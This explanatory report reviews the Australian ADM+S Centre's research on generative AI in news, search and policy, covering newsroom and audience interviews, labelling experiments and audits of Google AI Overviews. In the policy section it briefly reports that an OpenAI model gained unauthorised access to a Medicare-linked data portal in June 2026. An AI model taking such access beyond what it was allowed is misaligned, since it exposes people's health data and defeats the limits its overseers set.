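# Research by Australia's ADM+S Centre on Generative AI in News, Media and Everyday Life

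## The centre and its view of generative AI as automated decision-making

ADM+S, short for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, is a research centre in Australia that studies how computer systems make decisions and how those decisions affect people. It opened in 2020. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre, and eight other Australian universities have nodes. The Australian Research Council, a public body that funds university research, pays for it. UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, a page by a member university, gives 2027 as the end of the funding. ADM+S's own policies page still lists 2026, probably because nobody has updated it.

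Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, choices that people or institutions would otherwise make. In Australia's notorious Robodebt scheme, the government used automated income averaging to bill welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe. The centre studies much more than welfare. APO's *Automated Decision-Making + Society*, a profile in an online policy library, lists four research programs (data, machines, institutions and people) that cut across work on news and media, mobilities, health and social services.

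In the centre's first years, researchers mapped where automated systems had spread in Australia and built tools for observing them. Platforms give outsiders little access, so two projects relied on data donation, in which volunteers let researchers see the search results or advertisements that platforms show them.

The second half of the centre's life began in July 2024 with a new set of larger projects. In ADM+S's announcement (2024), the director, Julian Thomas, described a move on from "discovery and investigation". The eleven projects cover subjects from mobile advertising and search engines to regulation and digital exclusion. Only two have generative AI in their names. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code in response to a prompt. The centre added it to a programme it had designed for something else.

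### The 2023 report to government

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, wanted advice. At his request, the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the government, commissioned a rapid report (Dela Cruz, 2023, *Generative AI*). The council asked how the new models could help or harm Australia over the next two, five and ten years, and how other advanced economies were responding.

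The answer came in March 2023 as a Rapid Response Information Report, *Generative AI*, by Bell, Thomas and colleagues. Two of its four lead authors, Thomas and Jean Burgess, are directors of ADM+S. The other two, Genevieve Bell and Shazia Sadiq, came from the Australian National University and the University of Queensland. Another 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers also worked on the report.

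Bell and colleagues contrasted analytic AI, which sorts, scores or predicts from existing data, with generative AI, which makes something new. An analytic system might flag a suspicious payment or rank job applicants. The contrast is awkward for a centre with "decision-making" in its name, because analytic AI is more obviously used to make decisions.

The report also covers the stages at which developers shape what a generative model produces. Broadly, they choose the training data, train the model on it, adjust the trained model using examples and human ratings of its answers, and filter its inputs and outputs. So people have made many choices before any user types a prompt. This adds some weight to the other concern raised in the report, that a few foreign companies control the technology, since Australians use the models but have little say in how they are built.

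The technical passages are best read as a record of early 2023, and one of them was doubtful even then. The report gives a parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size) for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, but a footnote lists the model's size as unknown.

### The Generative Authenticity project

ADM+S's *Generative Authenticity* describes the centre's main attempt to connect generative AI with its older subject, automated decision-making. The project studies synthetic media, meaning images, sound, video or text made or altered by automated means, and the emerging systems for dealing with them. The researchers call these systems authenticity infrastructure. The term covers detectors, which estimate whether AI made a file; watermarks, hidden signals that a generator leaves in its output; and provenance records, which travel with a file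 and show where it came from and who edited it.

The project studies what happens when someone doubts that a video or a person is genuine. For example, a newsroom receives a video of an air strike from an unknown account, or a caller asks a welfare agency to change the bank details on a file. An automated system judges whether the video or caller is genuine. A person then has to decide whether to publish the video or make the payment, and explain why. The project explicitly includes this last stage, which gets less attention than the accuracy of detectors. Errors do harm at this stage because a false alarm can keep real testimony from being published or cut off someone's income, and the person affected will want a better explanation than a score.

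Even if the generator has decided nothing, the detector has made a decision about a particular person, so the link to ADM is clear. The project page calls authenticity a "central target" for automated decision-making systems in the media environment.

The researchers plan to map what they call "Authenticity-as-a-Service", the business of supplying such checks, including how it operates and who profits. They also plan to compare rival techniques in a Generative AI Test Range, an environment for simulating real situations. The partners are the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), which is the national public broadcaster, and the Hans Bredow Institut, a German media research institute. Each supplies an investigator. So far ADM+S lists one publication under the project, a 2025 working paper on voice AI, and no results from the Test Range.

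The project also treats authenticity as a contested cultural idea, which is harder to build into a detector. Phoebe Matich, a research fellow on the project, presented work in Britain on two cases of AI-generated media "witnessing", according to ADM+S's *Building international connections on Generative AI and Authenticity* (2025). Matich stressed that the same technology has benevolent and malevolent uses, and returned with the idea that journalists could use AI to protect confidentiality. If a journalist replaced a frightened witness's face with a generated one, the testimony could still be true. A detector that correctly labelled the image "AI-generated" would not tell the audience whether to believe the witness, which is what they care about.

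*Authenticity controversies* (2026), an article in *Media, Culture & Society*, covers the same subject. It starts from the traditional view of media witnessing as a relational practice, in which people give testimony to oppression through media, and explores how AI-generated content changes the struggle over what is authentic. On that view, authenticity depends partly on the relation between witness and audience, so examining the file alone cannot settle it. The article may well come from Matich's project, but the only evidence for this is the shared subject.

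### Whether generated content decides anything

The claim that generative AI is itself a matter of automated decision-making (ADM) is broader than the claim about detectors and needs more argument. Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) come closest to making that argument in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, the centre's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. They write that ADM "is not the same thing as AI", though AI can facilitate it.

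Part of Weatherall and colleagues' case is that large models had begun to reason, adapt and plan. They liken this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "system 2" thinking, which is slower than the fast, pattern-matching "system 1", and they call it the core of decision-making. They say most research on explaining AI dealt with simpler tasks, such as showing which parts of an image led a system to recognise it, and very little dealt with systems that plan. The argument has held up, since AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, but it applies only to models that act.

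A second strand concerns selection. Weatherall and colleagues group generative AI with the systems that already run search, recommendation, content moderation and advertising. They point out that people often encounter it without choosing to, because companies build it into products. Google's AI Overview, for example, is an AI-written summary placed above the ordinary search results. Software selects the facts, sources and emphasis, as an editor or the reader would otherwise do, so the AI Overview fits the definition of ADM quite well. Researchers can test this selection with a platform audit, in which they send planned queries to a deployed system and compare what it returns. The centre's search project uses this method.

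But much generated content, such as a birthday poem, involves no decision about anyone. If a model's choice of words counted as a decision, a spell-checker would be a decision-maker too, and the term would be too broad to be useful. The category in Australian law is much narrower. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect a person's rights or interests. Most chatbot answers would fall outside this requirement.

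Neither the submissions nor the project descriptions address this objection. The closest they come is an observation from the centre's survey of automated systems in the New South Wales government, carried out with the state's ombudsman, that it is not straightforward to say where an ADM system begins and ends. This is true, and it helps with mixed cases, such as an official who reads a generated summary of a file before ruling on it, but it does not answer the objection in the case of the poem.

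A different idea, information integrity, covers the remaining cases. It refers to the accuracy, traceable origin and reliability of the information people receive. Weatherall and colleagues warn that generating content cheaply and at scale amplifies scams, abuse and disinformation, and makes it harder to tell which material is authentic. A thousand fake news photographs do damage even if no system makes a decision about anyone. The centre therefore has two separate grounds for its interest in generative AI, and the decision-making one is strong for search answers, agents and detectors but weak for most creative and private use.

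### Advice to government, and what the government did

In their 2024 Senate submission, Weatherall and fifteen colleagues mainly asked for legal duties that apply before harm occurs, such as risk assessment, testing and monitoring, because Australian law mostly leaves people to seek redress afterwards. For government use of AI, they favoured Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as a first blueprint because it is simple and applies whatever technology an agency uses. But they noted that it regulates process and has few ways of forbidding a harmful outcome, whereas the European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright. They also asked for better access to platform data for independent researchers, more money for safety research, and a definition of AI safety that includes environmental damage.

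In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legal duties for high-risk AI, which it called "mandatory guardrails". They included human oversight and ways to challenge an AI decision. Three members of the centre, Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, sat on the expert group that led the work, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024).

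Thirteen researchers then responded to the proposal in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024), calling the guardrails incomplete but worth introducing immediately. They wanted an AI Act to impose the guardrails across the economy, binding rules that officials could update without a new act of parliament, and a central AI body to keep the system current. Given who had helped to draft the proposal, their support is not an independent endorsement. However, the Senate committee reached a similar view, and iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* quotes its call for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses.

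The government instead dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 and relied on existing law. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), who all contributed to the Senate submission, called this a "major reversal". In its reply to the Senate, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that established laws would remain the foundation of its approach. It gave a new AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test models and advise ministers, but said the institute would not be a regulator. It was also still developing a legal framework for ADM in government services, which the royal commission on Robodebt had recommended in 2023.

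Policy changed again in July 2026, when the government set up an Office of AI to design and legislate a national standard, with mandatory requirements for large data centres and copyright protections, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Ministers also published five safety priorities, including a digital duty of care for technology companies and, once more, the framework for ADM in federal agencies. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and co-author of the Senate submission, criticised these as mostly old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years.

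On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable models) and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. The government was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system.

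The announced safeguards would give the centre's researchers some of what they asked for, with binding duties set in advance and a body to enforce them. But the announcement concerns the security of a few developers, whereas the abandoned guardrails would also have bound organisations that use high-risk AI, the cases closest to the centre's subject. As of early December 2026, the safeguards are not yet law. There is no sign that the submissions brought them about, and a security breach explains the timing well.

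### What counts as the centre's work

ADM+S is a network of people who mostly hold university posts, so it is hard to say which research belongs to the centre. The Generative Authenticity project alone has chief investigators, associate investigators, partner investigators, research fellows, doctoral students and affiliates. TJ Thomson of RMIT, whose studies of newsrooms and news audiences are among the best-known research connected with the centre, is an affiliate of the project. Sources can also differ on a person's role, as with Silvia Montaña-Niño, who is an associate investigator according to the centre and an affiliate according to the University of Melbourne's *Generative Authenticity*.

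Where a work was published doesn't reliably show whether it represents the centre's view either. The article by Goldenfein and colleagues on the National AI Plan first ran in The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, and both the centre and the University of Melbourne carry it. A government council commissioned the 2023 report, and half its lead authors worked outside the centre.

Research is best counted as the centre's own only if the centre published it, one of its projects produced it, or the authors acknowledge the centre's funding. A study by an affiliate with other funding is related research, and it would be a mistake to infer the centre's views from it. Even a formal submission needs careful reading, since Weatherall and colleagues warn that not every contributing author, let alone every centre member, agrees with everything in theirs.

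## Interviews with photo editors and news audiences

By that standard, TJ Thomson's interviews with photo editors and news audiences are partly the centre's work. Thomson and three co-authors brought the interviews together in RMIT University's *Generative AI & Journalism* (2025), which they launched at ADM+S. The launch announcement, RMIT University's *AI-generated journalism falls short of audiences' expectations*, lists the centre's Australian Research Council grant among the funding sources, alongside two German internet institutes and several bodies at RMIT and QUT.

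The 2025 report covers six research activities between 2022 and 2024, with fieldwork in seven countries, and deals mostly with images. This focus is sensible because people treat news photographs as evidence of real events, and anyone can now generate a convincing fake.

### What photo editors feared and allowed

For *Generative Visual AI in News Organizations*, Thomson, Thomas and Matich (2024) interviewed 20 photo editors, or people in equivalent jobs, at 16 news organisations in seven countries. They asked how the editors saw and used text-to-image generators, and whether their organisations had rules about these tools.

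The editors worried most about deception, then about photographers losing work, then about copyright, according to Thomson's summary for publishers (2024), also called *Generative visual AI in news organizations*. One editor expected that even a clear caption would leave "a shockingly large amount of people who won't see that part" and would think the picture was real. Another complained that image generators were in effect stealing illustrators' work. On jobs, Thomson said in a talk that a corporate subscription to the image generator Midjourney costs about as much as three days' pay for a New York Times photojournalist, according to *Journalists' Approaches to Generative Visual AI in Their Work* (Bruns, 2024).

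Detection came fourth among the editors' concerns. They did not always know whether AI had made or altered a picture. Some had looked at Content Credentials, a type of provenance record, but adopting it meant buying new cameras and rebuilding archives and websites. Editors also worried about bias. One repeatedly prompted an image generator for a South Asian woman in a top and trousers, but it kept producing a woman in a sari.

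Most of the photo editors still saw uses for generative AI. They were most comfortable with illustrations that nobody would mistake for a photograph, especially for subjects that are hard to photograph, such as bitcoin or AI itself. They also liked the idea of asking a chatbot how to convey the depth of the Mariana Trench, or of generating a mood board to show a freelancer what they wanted. Some would use AI to depict the distant past. Only a minority saw AI as a chance to cut costs.

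Just over a third of the 16 organisations, probably six, had a policy on AI images, according to *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation* (Zheng, 2024). Two outlets barred staff from generating any AI images, and three barred only photorealistic ones. Some others allowed AI images when the story was about AI.

Thomson argued against outright bans, which he called almost impossible to enforce and likely to put an outlet at a competitive disadvantage. His point about enforcement is convincing, since editors couldn't always recognise AI images themselves. But interviews with photo editors can't test his prediction about competition. They also can't show how common any policy was across the industry, because one more outlet with a policy would have raised the share by six percentage points. They are much better evidence of how editors reasoned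 when the tools were new.

### Whether the fears are new

*Old Threats, New Name?* (Matich, Thomson and Thomas, 2025) examines how far AI is responsible for three threats often raised in the literature (misinformation, weaker objectivity and job losses) by comparing them with older disputes in journalism, such as those over smartphone cameras and social media. The argument is conceptual, but it also draws on input from dozens of people in the industry.

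On misinformation, they argue that people tend to accept a realistic picture at a glance, and that news photography has always depended on this habit. On jobs, they point out that news organisations had been shrinking their visual staff for two decades. Matich told QUT (2025) that fears about generative AI are "misdirected" because they mask economic motives. The authors want newsrooms to make clear commitments about replacing people with AI and to write their policies with audiences. They also urge photographers to keep organising.

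The argument is more convincing about jobs than about deception. A photographer who loses a job to a cost-cutting manager is in much the same position whether or not software takes over the work. But faking a news photograph used to require skill or a staged scene, and now it requires only a short typed prompt. People's habit of trusting pictures may be as old as photography, but it does more harm when fakes are so easy to make.

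*A Rupture in Photojournalism Practices?* draws on interviews in Italy with 15 photo editors, photojournalists and documentary photographers, and suggests that AI images could continue existing trends in illustration rather than break with them. This applies to legitimate use by newsrooms and provides little evidence about fakes made by other people.

### Australian newsrooms in late 2024

For *Gen AI and Journalism* (2025), Attard, Davis and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) interviewed 13 editors and six product leads from 14 media organisations between August and November 2024. The team then held a workshop with ADM+S and RMIT. They had conducted similar interviews in 2023, so they could see what had changed.

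In 2023 newsrooms had mostly kept generative AI out of what the public saw. A year later a few were using it for service information, such as weather reports and fuel prices, and broadcasters were testing synthetic voices. Most of the organisations had formal internal guidelines. That share is higher than the photo editors' "just over a third", but the two are hard to compare because the outlets were different and a general AI guideline may not mention images.

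Image generation was still used mainly for internal experiments and data visualisations. In one test, the ABC used AI to widen a photograph of a racing car, and the software filled the edges with garbled advertising. Matt Brown, the ABC's news standards editor, did not think this was a "horrific distortion of the truth" but still considered the image untrustworthy. The Daily Telegraph, a Sydney newspaper, is less careful. It often illustrates its opinion columns with AI images, some of them fairly photorealistic, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Generative AI is already being used in journalism* (2025).

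The reasons for caution were practical as well as principled. Many of the people Attard and colleagues interviewed thought that checking the output took more time than the tool saved. The ABC, for example, dropped a plan to turn online articles into radio scripts because its journalists found the results unreliable. Such practical reasons stop applying as the tools improve, and the tools have improved a great deal since 2024. Financial pressure could also make newsrooms less cautious. An interviewee in commercial television, whose organisation did not then generate images, imagined that in ten years it might need AI "to create a rendering of a true event".

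These interviews are a poor guide to what newsrooms do in late 2026, and they lean towards larger organisations. Writing for Poynter, an American journalism institute, Thomson and his co-authors say that many smaller outlets still have no AI policy, sometimes because staff think the operation is small enough to monitor. That is a weak reason, because cameras and editing software increasingly contain AI that journalists don't know about.

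### What 60 readers would accept

For the audience study, Thomson and colleagues interviewed 60 news consumers in Germany and Australia. The first results appeared in the 2025 report, and the full article, *News Audiences' Acceptance of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Journalism*, followed in April 2026. The researchers drew on the technology acceptance model, which explains people's willingness to use a technology mainly by how useful and how easy to use they expect it to be. They asked participants what they already knew about generative AI, then took them through 23 specific ways a journalist could use it, such as transcribing an interview or generating a news presenter.

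About a quarter of the interviewees were confident that they had encountered generative AI in journalism, another quarter were confident that they had not, and half were unsure or only suspected that they had. These figures are a poor measure of how much newsrooms use AI. The most common encounter was a news story about a viral fake, such as an image of Princes William and Harry embracing at the coronation, and people may read AI-edited articles every day without knowing it.

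Almost all the audience members interviewed (98%, which fits 59 of 60) thought it important for news organisations to have AI policies. That is easy to agree with, so their more specific demands are more informative. They wanted the policies to be a few plain bullet points, and many expected a human to check AI content before publication. About a fifth wanted journalists to use AI as little as possible, mostly out of concern for jobs.

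The interviewees' acceptance of the use cases depended first on the stage of production. In a conference abstract in Eder and Sjøvaag's *Artificial Intelligence in Journalism from a Global Perspective* (2025), Thomson, Thomas and Venema report that people were most comfortable with brainstorming and with enriching existing material, such as adding keywords to photographs. They were less comfortable with editing and creating content. The Reuters Institute's *Unpacking audience concerns about AI and news* describes a similar preference for behind-the-scenes uses, so this pattern probably holds beyond the 60 interviewees.

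Among creative uses of AI, people preferred illustrations to photorealistic images, and pictures of the distant past or future to pictures of the present. The photo editors made much the same distinctions. This is probably because nobody expects a photograph of ancient Rome to exist, so a generated one can't pass for evidence. That reasoning doesn't apply to old photographs animated with AI, which most participants also accepted, even though the software invents movements that no camera recorded and a viewer could mistake the result for archive film.

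People were also more comfortable with tools they had used themselves. For example, they accepted journalists blurring part of an image because they did the same on video calls. Familiarity may well reassure people, but blurring a background is also one of the least risky things a journalist can do with AI, and the interviews can't separate the two explanations. If the low risk explains their comfort, wider use of image generators at home won't make people more comfortable with generated images in the news.

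Disclosure and accuracy made a difference too, and here the 2025 report gives percentages.

### How many people the percentages stand for

MediaPost's *The AI Comfort Zone* quotes percentages from the report for three use cases, including background video generated from a text prompt, the kind that runs behind a reporter's voice. MediaPost does not give the number of people behind each percentage, but readers can work out the likely numbers.

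| Use case | Comfortable outright | Comfortable, including with conditions | Uncomfortable | Likely number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D models | 70.3% (38) | 90.7% (49) | 9.2% (5) | 54 |
| Background video | 28.3% (15) | 60.3% (32) | 39.6% (21) | 53 |
| Virtual presenter | 6.45% (2) | 9.6% (3) | not given | 31 |

For the virtual presenter, 2 out of 31 is the only fraction that gives 6.45% in a group of 60 or fewer. The other figures fit if they were truncated rather than rounded. Some interviewees probably did not judge every use case.

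Fifteen people were comfortable with background video unconditionally, and another 17 were comfortable if the newsroom disclosed the use, the video showed something generic, or it showed no people. MediaPost combines these conditions, so the increase from 28.3% to 60.3% is not the effect of a label alone. For the presenter, disclosure was the only condition, and it made one more person comfortable.

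If the 31 people were a random sample of the public, the share comfortable with a virtual presenter could plausibly be from about 2% to 21%, and the share comfortable with background video, with conditions, from about 47% to 72%. These ranges are far apart, so it is safe to say that the interviewees disliked the presenter much more. But 60 people who agreed to a long interview are not a random sample, so 6.45% is not a reliable estimate of the share of "readers" who accept AI presenters. MediaPost also calls the research a "global study", although the audience interviews took place in only two countries.

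The large differences between use cases are still useful to editors, as are the conditions people set. A newsroom that wanted to use generated background video would do well to avoid showing people in it. The dislike of artificial presenters is also awkward for broadcasters, who are interested in synthetic voices. According to Attard and colleagues, the radio company ARN had an AI host with a cloned voice on air for six months before announcing it, though this was on a hip-hop show, not in the news. A voice reading the weather may bother people less than an artificial face reading the headlines, but these figures don't cover that comparison.

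### Labels in interviews and in experiments

The interviewees wanted labels at the very start of an item, always in the same place, and on the image itself instead of in a caption. Many wanted to know how much of a piece a human had made. Some suggested a universal symbol, or an explanation that would appear when a reader hovered over the image.

Experiments suggest meeting these wishes would not win back much trust. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, Li and Lu (2026) ran an online experiment with 1,171 people and found that AI images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, however the organisation disclosed them. People responded better when the organisation said it used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it did so to save money or gave no reason. This is encouraging for Matich's idea of using generated faces to protect witnesses, though trust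 still stayed below the level for real photographs.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured people's behaviour as well as their stated views in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. They showed 2,870 British adults the same real article about protests in California, with either the original agency photograph, credited or uncredited, or a closely matched AI image, labelled or unlabelled. Participants could then request the outlet's weekly newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% did so in each group, with no significant differences. The sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

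Respondents could hardly tell the images apart. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Labelling the AI image raised its figure only to 51.6%, so nearly half of those shown the label still said the image wasn't AI-generated. This supports the photo editor's concern about captions. However, respondents had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing.

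People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they randomly assigned the images and labels, not the beliefs. Someone who already dislikes an outlet may be both quicker to suspect a fake and less keen on its newsletter. To address this, the researchers looked only at the change in belief caused by the random labelling. They found lower ratings of the outlet's quality, but the result for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether belief affected them.

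They also make the misleading claim that AI images raise demand when people fail to notice them, which could be read as an argument for not disclosing them. Among people who misjudged the image, those shown the AI image thought it was real, and those shown the real photograph thought it was AI, so the comparison only repeats the gap in demand between people who trusted the picture and people who didn't. Within each of those groups, demand did not differ systematically between people who saw the AI image and people who saw the photograph.

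The two experiments disagree less than they seem to. Li and Lu measured trust, and participants in Adena and colleagues' experiment also rated the outlet lower when they saw the labelled AI image instead of the credited photograph, though they were about as likely to ask for the newsletter. A slightly lower opinion of an outlet may not be enough to change whether people ask for a free newsletter.

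The interview and experiment findings differ mainly because participants were asked different things. The interviewers asked how newsrooms ought to behave, and people considering that question will usually prefer that newsrooms label their use of AI rather than hide it. Li and Lu compared AI images with real photographs, and people can want AI images labelled and still be wary of the ones that are. Interviewers also spend an hour or so directing people's attention to AI, whereas most readers glance at a picture and move on.

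People may also read too much into a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that labels lowered trust even in true headlines because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. More precise wording might help. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". That supports the interviewees who wanted to know how much of a piece was human work.

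The experiments are also limited, because they mostly test a single exposure, while a newsroom has to keep its readers for years. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, comes closest to addressing this problem. In its preliminary results, an AI byline shown at the start did not significantly reduce credibility, but credibility fell when people learned only afterwards that AI was involved. For a newsroom that uses AI anyway, the relevant comparison is between labelling it now and risking that readers find out later.

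## Audits of chatbots and AI search summaries

Researchers at ADM+S and elsewhere have used platform audits of chatbots and Google's AI Overviews to study the answers people get from AI tools they already use. Interviews can't show this, although they can show what people would accept from AI in the news.

### How a platform audit works

The researchers write a list of queries and put each one to every system under the same conditions, such as the same city and type of device and an empty chat history, so that differences in the answers don't come from the set-up. Then they sort the answers into categories, such as "contradicts the false claim" or "declines to answer", and compare the counts. Usually at least two people sort some of the same answers to check that the categories are clear.

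*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) adapted its method from a 2023 audit of social media platforms. That audit tested whether people could still reach the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik after European governments acted against them, so the auditors could check the results against a public rule. Chatbot companies publish little about their guardrails (the measures meant to stop harmful or false answers), so an auditor has to guess the rule from the answers.

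Test accounts with no history allow a fair comparison, but real users have histories. In the first phase of the centre's Australian Search Experience project, more than 1,000 volunteers donated over 350 million search results in the year from July 2021. ADM+S Centre's *The Australian Search Experience 2.0* reports that Google and other major search engines hardly personalised results for generic queries, except by location. This is reassuring about ordinary links, but less so about newer products. beSpacific's *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* reports that Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, can now draw on a user's Gmail, photos and calendar. A test account without that data would not reproduce the personalisation.

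Audits also go out of date quickly. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI Overviews spread from 7 to 229 countries and territories between 2024 and 2025, and that the share of Covid queries they answered rose from 1% to over 66%.

### Political searches in Australia

The second phase of the Australian Search Experience examined AI Overviews. In *A search changer* (2026), Weinbrand, a doctoral student at QUT, analysed more than 17,000 Google results from Australia, on desktop and mobile, between April and June 2025. The queries covered political issues, elections, politicians and political news. Australia held a federal election that May, so errors about politics during this period could do particular harm.

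Nearly half of the searches produced an AI Overview, according to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), although Google had suggested it would limit the feature for hard news. Weinbrand listed the possible parts of an AI Overview, grouped the summaries by structure, and tested which kinds of query went with which structure. Queries about political issues tended to produce long, elaborate summaries, and those about political news shorter ones. Sometimes Google showed only a message that no AI Overview was available, most often for political figures and sensitive topics. The message gave no reason, so users couldn't tell a technical fault from a deliberate refusal.

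Weinbrand suggests that Google may have chosen to treat current events more cautiously than long-running topics. This is plausible, but an audit can't establish intent. Long-running topics also have more background material to summarise, which could produce the same pattern.

The main results concern the form of the summaries, not which outlets they cited. Form affects how easily readers can trace a claim, and the long summaries often lacked prominent in-text links. Weinbrand proposes sections that users can expand or collapse, a count of the sources behind each citation icon, and a ranking of cited sources by authority. The count would be useful and easy to add. The ranking is more troublesome because Google would presumably have to decide which sources are authoritative on a disputed political question, and its power as a gatekeeper is already a concern in the study.

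### An independent audit of 11,500 queries

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader audit, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, which has no apparent connection to the centre. On 7 and 8 December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to Google through an automated service that simulated a phone in New Jersey, and put the same queries to Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested separate query sets about American politicians and trending topics. The share of searches that produced an AI Overview varied widely.

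| Type of query in the audit by Grossman and colleagues | Example | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Complex questions from Reddit | What determines if a phosphorylated protein is on or off? | 94.6% |
| American politicians | What is the politician [name] known for? | 93.8% |
| Factual questions | when was the first cell phone call made | 86.2% |
| The same questions as keywords | first cell phone call | 76.5% |
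| Typical searches by real users | public aid office locations | 51.5% |
| Shopping searches | star lamp projector galaxy | 17.4% |
| Trending topics | who won jake paul or anthony joshua | 8.1% |

Weinbrand's "nearly half" therefore describes one list of political queries at one time, and a different list could have given a very different figure. Weinbrand found that refusals were concentrated in queries about politicians, while Grossman and colleagues found a summary almost every time in their American audit. These findings may not conflict, because the audits covered different countries and dates, and Grossman and colleagues asked one bland question about each politician, phrased in a way that tends to produce a summary.

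The low figure for trending topics suggests that Google did limit AI Overviews for breaking news in late 2025. That may have changed since. In March 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) described several recent examples, but a few examples from a trade journalist are weak evidence of a trend.

Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. AI Overviews drew less on popular websites and more on Google's own, including YouTube. The low overlap is less striking given that, in a smaller sample, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's. But people choose to use Bing, while Google shows AI Overviews by default.

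Grossman and colleagues also say that generative search relies on less credible sources for political queries. The evidence is thin for AI Overviews, where 11.4% of the rated sources had a questionable credibility rating, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. About half the sources had no rating. Gemini's figure of 15.0% gives more reason for concern.

A third of the AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or no, including on whether militaries should use robots. One AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet happened. It cited several sources, but only a satirical Facebook post claimed he had won.

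The summaries' sources also varied between identical queries. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice at the same moment, from the same simulated place and device, the two AI Overviews shared 66% of their sources on average, compared with 78% for ordinary search results. An auditor who sends each query only once can easily mistake this random variation for a real difference between topics.

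### How Google and others describe the summaries

Another paper from the Australian Search Experience, *Framing the future of search* (2026), examines how Google, technology journalists and search marketers write about AI Overviews. Search marketers help websites rank higher in results. The researchers analysed more than 600 English-language articles from a one-year period, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026).

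Google promoted AI Overviews as fast and convenient. Journalists wrote about errors, such as a recommendation to put glue on pizza, and about sources disappearing from view. Marketers reported that websites were losing visibility and began selling ways to get clients into the AI summaries. Google's promotional language contrasts with its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information elsewhere.

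The researchers consider the absence of ordinary users' views a key finding, but it is less surprising given that they chose to study a company, journalists and marketers.

### What people look at

*An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) examined how people view search results that include AI summaries. The centre helped fund the experiment, which took place at RMIT in November and December 2025. Thirty-six people each completed ten search tasks on a copy of Google's results page, with an AI Overview above ten ordinary links, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

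On average, participants looked at the AI Overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links combined for 14.8 seconds, even though the links took up 2.7 times as much space. Participants did scroll past the summary, and all 36 looked at the first link at some point during the ten tasks, while 25 looked at the tenth. Attention and clicks declined down the list, as in older studies, but the AI Overview now held the top spot, where people have always looked most.

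Allawati and colleagues speculate that people read the summaries out of interest and not just because of their position. The experiment can't test this, because every page had an AI Overview at the top. Reading a summary's continuous text also takes longer than scanning a list of links. The participants were mostly young, all had degrees, and none of the tasks involved health or politics, so the results may not apply to the searches in Weinbrand's audit.

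Of the 33 people who answered written questions, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 chose the AI Overview, and the rest were undecided or mixed. The numbers were reversed for usefulness. Four people worried that the AI did not cite its sources. However, the researchers had removed the source links from the AI Overviews because they were incompatible with the eye-tracking equipment, so the results probably understate how much people would trust the real product.

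Hardly anyone uses those links, however. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 Americans and found clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Eight of Allawati and colleagues' participants mentioned the need to check AI summaries. Some may do so through the ordinary results, but in practice users seldom use the citations. This weakens the case for Weinbrand's design changes, since better citations help only the people who look at them.

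In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages, some with a summary that stressed the benefits of a topic and some with one that stressed its harms. People's attitudes moved towards the position in the summary. The slanted answers counted in an audit can therefore influence attitudes, although the audit can't show by how much.

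### Chatbots and conspiracy theories

FitzGerald and colleagues examined what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a conspiracy theory out of casual curiosity. Two of the six researchers are chief investigators at ADM+S, but a separate fellowship funded the work, so it counts as related research rather than the centre's own.

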